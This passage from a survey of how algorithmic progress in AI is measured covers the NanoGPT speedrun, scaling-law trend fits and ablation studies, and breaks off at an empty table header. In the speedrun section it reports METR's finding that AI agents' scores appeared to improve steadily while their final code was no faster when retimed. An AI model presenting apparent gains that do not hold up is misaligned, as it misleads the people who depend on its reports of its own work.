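The most detailed record comes from *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a hobby contest open to anyone. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. Contestants may change the network, the training rule and the code, but not the stream of text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target. The contest started from Karpathy's 2024 rebuild of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

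| Date | Time | Speed-up since the start | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 | Karpathy's rebuild |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8 | Muon, a new rule for updating the parameters |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | 8.9 | Newer network design, then a library for faster attention over long texts |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | 15 | Attention changes, a faster version of Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 31 | Dozens of changes, mostly worth 0.5–3% each |
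| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | 68 | Low-precision arithmetic, a smaller network, a table of common word sequences |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | 403 | Hints from a table of 37 billion tokens |

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

The 31-fold gain up to March 2026 took 22 months, a doubling every 4.4 months. That rate is weak evidence of the field's pace, because the contest began from a 2019 design and first had to catch up with published research. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. On a log scale, imported ideas account for more than half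 of the gain and invented ones for about a seventh. One record came only from a new release of PyTorch, the programming library the contestants use.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads roughly the same gain over 2019 to 2026 instead and gets a factor of 1.6 a year, or a doubling about every 17 months. That is close to the ImageNet result, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The same analysis used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record, and found that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Running the same operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1, because the 2024 starting code was already well optimised.

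Some records plainly exploit the contest, much as solver vendors tune to public benchmarks. Jordan banned one compiler setting that saved about three seconds in the timed run but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists one record that ruled out impossible tokens during the final test, which improves the score without improving the training, and another that fitted a limit on the number of documents per batch to the distribution in FineWeb. Each was worth less than 1%.

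Brunborg's own record is harder to classify. Web text is full of quotations, adverts and stock phrases that appear too few times for a small network to memorise. Brunborg used the machine's idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. During training the network receives the table's most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss drops from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2. This record was a sixfold improvement, more than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

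Using hints is a real method, and it does what the rules reward. But the baseline used 10 billion tokens, so the hints would be worse by Dorner's measure, which counts data. The gain would probably be smaller for a large model, which memorises more without hints.

Some gains carry over to bigger models. Developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Jordan scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, against $576 for Karpathy's version. This 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the gain on the small model, which was about 3.4 times faster than its baseline at the time. Jordan concedes that other tricks, such as squeezing the network's raw scores into a fixed range, are unlikely to scale. A tweak to that trick took 4.8% off the record in January 2025.

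Karpathy's later project, nanochat, accepts a change only if it works across model sizes. In January 2026 he reported matching the 2019 GPT-2 on 22 tests for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 originally (quoted in Willison, 2026). That 600-fold fall in cost includes the effects of cheaper hardware, which *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts at about a factor of 11 up to 2024, and of better training text, which the speedrun holds fixed.

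The speedrun also provides rare evidence of how much work a record takes. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, though the estimate is very uncertain. METR also ran AI agents on the March 2026 code and found that an agent's best score so far overstates its progress, because the best of many noisy runs is partly luck. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to improve the code steadily, but their final code was no faster than the starting code when METR timed it again.

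Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers a side contest that fixes the network and counts training steps. Two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. This saves 2% of a run that takes perhaps 1.4 chip-hours, so it would take about half a million runs to save as much compute as the search used. Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists a best result of 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5.

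## Estimating a trend from hundreds of models

When researchers measure progress by the compute needed to match one score, the result depends on the score they choose. Ho and colleagues looked for published language models that came close to the loss of three well-known ones, and found that the compute needed halved every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at that of GPT-2 and every 6.9 months at that of Gopher. On ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for networks whose first guess is right on 60% of the images, and 0.67 months for 88%. Early networks might never have reached 88% with any amount of compute.

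Both teams therefore collected models of every quality instead of choosing a score, and fitted one formula that predicts a model's score from its size, amount of training data and publication date. The date stands in for better methods. If a 2020 model beats a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

### Effective parameters, data and compute

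Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting.

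To bring in better methods, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective amounts:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the date of publication, Y₀ is a base year, and g_N and g_D are annual rates in log points. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute is

C_eff = 6 × N_eff × D_eff = C × e^((g_N + g_D) × (Y − Y₀))

The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln(2) / (g_N + g_D) years.

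With t = Y − Y₀, and without E, which their data are too noisy to estimate, the fitted formula is

L = A × e^(−at) / N^α + B × e^(−bt) / D^β

where a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. The fit gives a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. Dividing gives g_N = 0.059 and g_D = 0.90, a total of 0.96 log points a year.

In a made-up example, a 2018 model has 200 million parameters and trained on 2 billion tokens, and a 2020 model has 1 billion parameters and trained on 4 billion tokens. Training used 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP respectively, a tenfold difference. With 2018 as the base year, the newer model has 1 billion × e^(2 × 0.059) = 1.12 billion effective parameters and 4 billion × e^(2 × 0.90) = 24.2 billion effective tokens. Reaching the same loss with 2018 methods would have required that many real parameters and tokens, and therefore 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 68 times the compute of the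 2018 model. The newer model used only 10 times as much, so better methods account for the remaining factor of 6.8.

### What the language models showed

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers. They had all the data required for the formula for 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023. The losses come from three standard test sets: two made from Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank. They gave each test set its own A and B but used the same exponents and rates for all three, and kept at most three models from any one paper so that a few large papers would not dominate.

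To choose among about 90 versions of the formula, they left out one model at a time and predicted its loss from the others. Versions that assumed no improvement over time had an average squared error of about 0.063, compared with 0.049 for the preferred version. So the date helps predict the loss, even after allowing for size and data.

They then refitted the formula 100 times on random resamples of the models. The median halving time was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 0.99 log points a year (0.58 to 1.85). The table shows how the result changed when they altered the fit.

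| Version of the fit | Median halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 |
| Ten best formulas pooled | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 |
| With the floor E | 8.8 | 4.2–18.7 |
| With an allowance for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0–17.1 |
| With an allowance for similarity within papers | 8.1 | 2.9–13.8 |
| Counting repeated passes through the data, dropping models where the number is unknown | 3.5 | 1.4–20.9 |
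| The same, assuming one pass where it is unknown | 9.1 | 4.8–16.9 |

Most changes hardly move the median, but it falls by more than half in the version that drops about 90 models. All the versions use the same collection of models, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in the collection.

From the fitted trend, Ho and colleagues calculate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Compounding over nine years also magnifies the uncertainty, so the two ends of the interval correspond to gains of about 190-fold and about 17 million-fold.

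The language-model fit is weak evidence of whether better methods mainly saved text or parameters. In the central estimates, almost all of the saving comes from needing less text for the same loss and very little from needing fewer parameters, but neither rate differs significantly from zero on its own. Resamples that gave a high rate for one gave a low rate for the other, and only the combined rate was stable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the saving to parameters.

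### Shares of algorithms and compute

The share of progress credited to better methods depends on the order in which the causes are counted. Suppose an old model has a loss of 3.0. Better methods alone would reduce it to 2.6, more compute alone to 2.5, and both together to 2.3. Methods contribute 0.4 if they are counted first and 0.2 if they are counted second, so their average contribution is 0.3 of the total reduction of 0.7, or 43%. This average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

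With this method, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better methods. Better methods account for about 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, but only 5% from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 a year later. A simpler comparison of growth factors gives methods a larger share. Compute grew about a million-fold, while better methods contributed a factor of 22,000, or about 42% of the total on a log scale.

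### The earlier fit on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu had developed the approach on more than a hundred image classifiers. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they used the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which stays between 0 and 1:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = α₁ + α_year × (Y − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

d = β₁ + β_year × (Y − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Here c and d are the logarithms of the effective compute and data budgets, measured relative to AlexNet's. Because the compute and data parts are multiplied together, a network that is short of either cannot score well. The fit gives α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154, so a year of better methods helped about as much as 1.03 log points of extra compute. Resampling gave a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found a halving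 time of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy, which is well inside that interval.

Effective data grew an estimated 38% a year, but the interval runs from −47% to 134%. Better methods on ImageNet thus seem to have saved mainly compute, whereas the language-model fit suggests they saved mainly data. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a language model that needs fewer tokens also needs fewer operations, while the ImageNet formula counts only distinct images as data and counts repeated passes over them as compute.

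In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of the work, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The algorithmic share fell over time, from 65% between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L. Ho and colleagues also find that the algorithmic share fell for language models. They think the most likely reason is that spending on compute grew faster, since the pace of algorithmic progress did not clearly drop.

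### Compute and the calendar rise together

The most serious weakness of both fits is that later models are usually also larger. To see why this matters, reduce the language formula to a single term, L = A × e^(−bt) / C^β, and let compute grow at a steady rate g from a starting value C₀. Then

ln L = ln A − β ln C₀ − (βg + b) × t

The yearly fall in ln L is s = βg + b, and losses along the trend give only this sum. The rate of algorithmic progress is

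r = b / β = s / β − g

so it depends heavily on β, the exponent on compute. Suppose that ln L falls by 0.12 a year and compute quadruples every year, which makes g = 1.39:

| Exponent β | Algorithmic progress r (log points a year) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.61 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 8.2 |
| 0.06 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

An error of 20% in the exponent moves the halving time across most of the interval that Ho and colleagues report. To estimate β, researchers need models that lie off the trend, such as small models from later years. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scaling and better methods are hard to separate because they are correlated. When they used only the non-transformer models, about half of the collection, they got a central estimate of 8.8 months and an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is so wide that it is practically uninformative.

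Knowing the exponent would still not be enough if a new method's advantage grows with compute. If a new design's advantage over an old one grows with the cube root of compute, and compute quadruples every year, then efficiency measured against the old design rises by a factor of 1.59 a year even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of the measured progress arose this way. Extrapolating from small training runs to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues. On a log scale, 88% of their estimate came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the replacement of LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, by transformers, and a correction in 2022 to how developers divide compute between model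 size and data. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In their extrapolation, recent transformers improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but show no improvement over time relative to an ordinary transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

Ho and colleagues had tested a version of this idea by giving transformers their own exponents. The prediction error for left-out models rose slightly, from 0.049 to 0.050. This is weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues' account, because a few hundred noisy scores could easily hide a difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is also incomplete, because they extrapolate from runs of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to budgets of 10²². If compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep rising at the old pace under Ho and colleagues' formula, but most of the gains would stop under Gundlach and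 colleagues' account.

### Labs choose how much to train

Published models are also a selected sample. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that a lab decides how much compute to spend after small experiments have shown how good its methods are. In the formula, however, all labs have the same methods at any given date.

If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, their low losses make data look more useful than it is. The fitted exponent is then too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If labs with better methods train on less data because they need less, the exponent is too low and the estimate of progress too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data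 and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Nobody knows the sign of the real correlation. Whitfill's main clue is the exponent on data, which is about 0.04 in the fit but about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed. Since the rate is b/β, using 0.37 would cut the estimate by a factor of nine. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the cut is probably too large, because the experimental formula includes the floor E and the fitted one does not. Suppose the floor is 2.0 and a shortage of data adds 0.3. With an exponent of 0.37, ten times as much data lowers the loss from 2.30 to 2.13. With an exponent of 0.04 and no floor, it lowers the loss from 2.30 to 2.10. The two curves nearly coincide over this range despite the ninefold difference in exponents. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that the competing scaling laws have much the same slope in the range of compute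 where most of their models lie.

In the later post, Anson Ho accepts that the assumption of equal methods across labs is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The post gives a central estimate of threefold progress a year, with an interval, recalculated on updated data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The halving time could therefore be from two to about 20 months. Whitfill also found a bug in the original code, but correcting it changed little.

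### One rate, changing tests and better text

Both fits assume a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few networks, most of them from later years, to estimate a rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate changed once, at the start of a year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after each of these dates, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Their test could have missed a moderate change in the other years. When they treated the transformer as a separate one-off improvement, it was worth as much as multiplying compute by 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

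Testing practice changed over the same period. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 10%, which they consider too much for yearly changes in testing to explain. But some individual changes had much larger effects. Using pieces of words as tokens instead of whole words cut the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30%. Adding Wikipedia and other good text to another model's training data cut its perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. Each equals three to four years of progress at 10% a year. Ho and colleagues also roughly calculate that models' use of longer stretches of text could account for an improvement 10–60% as large as the whole estimated trend in methods. Some of these changes are real advances, but a fit that uses only dates cannot separate real advances from changes in the test.

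The formula accounts for the amount of training text but not its quality, so better text also counts as algorithmic progress. For this reason, Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, considers the term "algorithmic progress" misleading. A retraining experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) supports this view, as better data gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

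### Progress after pretraining

Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training, the further training and other techniques that developers apply to a model after it has learned to predict text. This omission matters more now than it did in 2023. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 show how much the method can miss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss on the company's main internal test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. But Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Unless GPT-5.2 used far less compute, the formula would give almost no algorithmic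 progress between the two, although OpenAI's models became much more capable in that period. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Newer estimates therefore replace the loss with measures of what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine scores from many tests and find a faster rate of about sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same equation as above, r = s/β − g, but takes s from the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds 3.5-fold progress a year, close to the original estimate. It avoids fitting β to the historical trend, but its value for β comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and may not hold for others.

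## Switching single improvements on and off

A trend fitted to publication dates gives an estimate of how much methods improved, but doesn't show which changes were responsible. To find out, researchers run ablation experiments. They remove one improvement from a finished solver or network, hold everything else fixed and measure how much more time or compute the same result takes. They can also add one improvement to an old system. Multiplying the single effects gives the total only if each improvement helps by the same factor whether or not the others are present.

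### When single effects do not multiply

The whole-sack diet problem shows how improvements can overlap. Plain branch-and-bound solves three LPs, and adding the cutting plane x + y ≥ 3 reduces that to two. Rounding up the lower bound also reduces it to two. Every sack costs 1, so the total cost must be a whole number, and since the first LP gives a cost of 8/3, no whole-sack diet can cost less than 3. The solver can then stop as soon as the first branch finds a diet that costs 3. A solver with both tricks still needs two LPs, so an ablation study that switched off one trick at a time would show no benefit from either, although switching off both means solving 1.5 times as many LPs.

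Improvements can also make each other more effective. The table gives invented running times for two improvements, A and B, that together make a program 16 times faster.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Gains from adding each alone, multiplied | Slowdowns from removing each alone, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B overlap | 800 s | 100 s | 100 s | 50 s | 8 × 8 = 64 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
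| A and B support each other | 800 s | 400 s | 400 s | 50 s | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 × 8 = 64 |

Removing improvements one at a time understates the total gain when they overlap and overstates it when they support each other. Adding them one at a time has the opposite bias. With two improvements, the product of the removal factors times the product of the addition factors always equals the square of the true total (64 × 4 = 16²), so one product is too high by the same factor as the other is too low. The Shapley average credits A and B with a factor of 4 each in both rows, so it doesn't show whether they overlap or support each other.

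### Solver components

Solver developers have run ablations since at least 2001, when Bixby and his co-workers analysed the main MILP components of CPLEX up to version 8.0. Bixby and Rothberg found in *Progress in computational mixed integer programming* (2007) that switching off presolve at the start of the search made the solver about ten times slower on average. Switching off cutting planes was the only change that slowed it more.

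The factor of ten compares a modern solver with the same solver with presolve switched off. It doesn't measure progress since any particular year, because early releases also had a simple presolve. According to Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2019), in *Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming*, presolve often determines whether a solver can handle a model at all. On models that it can't handle without presolve, the measured slowdown depends on the time limit.

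Achterberg and Wunderling repeated the analysis for CPLEX 12.5 in 2013. They grouped instances by the time of the slower run, with or without the component being tested, so that random slowdowns in either version affected the selection equally. Because of performance variability, choosing the instances that were slow without the component would have exaggerated its value.

Koch and colleagues did not try to divide their 50-fold MILP gain among components, because vendors don't disclose everything they add and a virtual best solver mixes programs with different components. Koch and colleagues also point out that the features of real solvers overlap as well as support each other, so the remaining features often make up for part of what a missing one did. For example, Bixby lists nine families of cutting planes in the new codes of 1998. Several families can remove the same fractional point,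 so dropping any one of them may look harmless.

### Retraining old language models

Gundlach and colleagues applied the same method to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version and tuned the learning rate for each variant. They measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on a collection of web text, the lowest loss that every variant could reach. At that loss, a model gives the right token a typical probability of about 0.5%, compared with 3.8% at the NanoGPT target.

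| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Newer formula for the units (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
| Newer way to encode word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44-fold |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Simpler rescaling (RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation) | 1.09-fold |
| Newer rule for updating parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67-fold |
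| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05-fold |

No single change made a twofold difference. The modern transformer differs from one close to the original 2017 design in its unit formula, word-order encoding, rescaling and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate effects of these changes predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute, but when the team reverted all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold.

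This pattern fits parts that support each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. But some of the discrepancy comes from the measurement, because the 3.55 is based on single training runs and the 1.33 on curves fitted to many runs. When they measured the whole package with single runs, they found a 2.7-fold gain, much closer to the prediction.

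Either way, changes of this size cannot explain a gain of 22,000-fold, so the team looked for improvements that help more at larger scale.

### Two loss curves with different slopes

They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. For each one they fitted

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where C is compute and 1.9 is the loss they assume no model can remove. The fit gives A = 74.9 and α = 0.089 for the older transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. To find the efficiency gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's:

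C_LSTM / C_transformer ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C_transformer^0.33

Because the two exponents differ, the gain grows with roughly the cube root of compute, much as the gain from replacing an n² method with an n log n one grows with n. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be constant. The table uses the published, rounded fits.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Gain |
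|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,290 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments. The older and the modern transformer have nearly equal exponents (0.089 and 0.093), so the fitted gain between them grows only from 1.1-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2.0-fold at 10²², much less than the gain over the LSTM.

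Even at a fixed budget of 10²² FLOP, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on which model has that budget. An LSTM needs 1,290 times as much compute to match a transformer that used 10²² FLOP, but a transformer needs only about 220 times less compute to match an LSTM that used 10²² FLOP, because the LSTM reaches a worse loss, where the curves are closer together. Christiano's two chess matches differ in the same way. This choice of which model's budget to fix also affects comparisons between studies. Gundlach and colleagues cite Sanderson and co-authors, who put the transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fits give about 40 if that is the LSTM's budget and about 130 if it is the transformer's.

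### Parameters versus data

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most extra compute on more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained.

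Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated how much compute the 2020 rule would have wasted, without running experiments on this change. With 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens of text, for a predicted loss of 2.23. The 2022 rule gives one with 5 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.14. A model built by the 2022 rule could reach 2.23 with 3.4 times less compute.

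The advantage is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and disappears at around 10¹⁹, where the two rules lead to nearly the same model. Kaplan and colleagues had worked at small scales, so their mistake made little difference at the time. The calculation assumes that developers really followed the 2020 rule until 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models, outsiders don't know which recipe the developers used.

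### The reconstructed total

Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a factor of 352, the corrected rule gives 3.7 and everything else gives about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. From 2012 to 2023, this is 0.74 log points a year, or a halving of the compute needed every 11 months. The factor of 2.6 is roughly the measured 1.33 multiplied by 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The team took that twofold gain from earlier papers, so most of the reconstruction's scale-independent progress does not come from the team's own experiments.

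The first version of the paper, in November 2025, gave a total of 6,930, and the abstract on the ICML site still does. The November 2026 revision used larger LSTMs and roughly halved the factor that grows with scale, but left the other factor at about 2.6.

Better tokenisers, which split text into tokens, might contribute a further gain of up to 1.68-fold, and better training text up to threefold. Together these would account for most of the 6.5-fold gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but Gundlach and colleagues consider both figures too uncertain to include.

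### Laboratories with little compute

A group that never trains large models does not get most of the 3,360-fold gain. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the first version of the paper. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. By this account, a laboratory that already used transformers in 2018 and stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP has gained about threefold since.

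The handful of components Gundlach and colleagues tested probably misses a good part of small-scale progress. The NanoGPT speedrun suggests this, with a 31-fold gain up to March 2026 at a similarly small scale (the starting run took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP). Some of that gain is specific to the contest and some comes from methods published after 2023, such as Muon, but a substantial part seems to remain after excluding both.

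Small laboratories may also find it harder to discover improvements that help at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers conclude from a literature survey and small tests that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements support this only in part. The transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of six to eight at the smallest scales they tested, so a group with very little compute could have noticed the advantage. However, nobody working near 10¹⁹ FLOP could have detected the error in the 2020 rule for dividing compute.

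Forethought adds that the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also grow with scale. It cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If it does, even less of the historical progress was available to small laboratories.

### Byrnes's reading

Steven Byrnes goes further in his blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he says he has no experience training language models. Like Gundlach and colleagues, he points out that the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM looks like yearly progress even if nobody changes the algorithm. He thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this.

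He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have brought less than a tenfold gain by 2026, or about 30% a year. He allows threefold for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 1.5-fold for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and twofold for tricks they left out. In the first version of the post, he put the total at three- to fivefold. He raised it after readers listed more than a dozen methods, drawn from recent Chinese models, that the paper had not tested. One of the paper's authors replied that such methods fall outside the period it covers, which ends in mid-2023.

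Byrnes puts other improvements in separate categories, including better training text, methods that let models handle longer texts, and software that uses the chips better. He argues that gains from better chip use cannot grow exponentially, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. One reader collected figures that fit this argument, with large training runs using about 30% of the chips' peak speed in 2019 and 38–55% between 2022 and 2025.

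As a check, Byrnes splits nanochat's 600-fold fall in cost since GPT-2 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better training text. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, and many other splits would fit equally well. The 31-fold gain in the speedrun is hard to reconcile with a factor of 5 for learning algorithms, unless much of that gain does not help outside the contest.

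Another reader objected that Ho and colleagues' data contain many transformers of different sizes from after 2018. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle show no progress. The objection is fair, because the formula does not compare every model with an LSTM. The fit can produce Byrnes's artefact only because size and date rose together in the data and the formula gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. Byrnes has shown how the eight-month figure could arise without new ideas, but not how much of it arose that way.

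### How far the small experiments reach

The factor of 352 depends on extrapolating two fitted lines several orders of magnitude beyond the data. The fitted exponents have a statistical uncertainty of at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues also tested a gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger than they measured. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed only the slope, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

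The tuning of the LSTM could easily cause an error of that kind. Its original recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off units. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If the fitted curve holds at that level, this had the same effect as using about eight times as much compute, a larger gain than any improvement in the ablation table. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, better settings might still narrow the gap at large scale.

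Anson Ho of Epoch AI raises a related worry that scale dependence may change with scale, so a slope measured on tiny models may not hold for large ones. He still thinks the paper lends "quite a bit of weight" to the idea that scale explains much of the measured progress, but notes that this doesn't explain why capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 post, when training compute grew little. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

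Ho also says the project was short of compute, and the final experiments took only three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Testing the last row of the table directly isn't feasible, since an LSTM would need 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second row would take much less compute to test. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 43 hours for the LSTM's 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, though the real run would probably be slower because LSTMs process text one token at a time.

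## Estimating progress from capability scores since 2023

The trend fits, the ablations and the NanoGPT speedrun all measure progress by a language model's pretraining loss, so they miss gains from post-training. Developers measure that loss on the base model, before the reinforcement learning stage in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower the loss either. To multiply 17 by 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. A loss test uses fixed text, so the model has to predict "408" straight after "17 × 24 =", without writing out the steps. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, concedes that such reasoning leaves the loss unchanged while drastically increasing what models can do.

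The best evidence of the gap comes from Anthropic, which published its losses for the first time in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
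|---|---|---|
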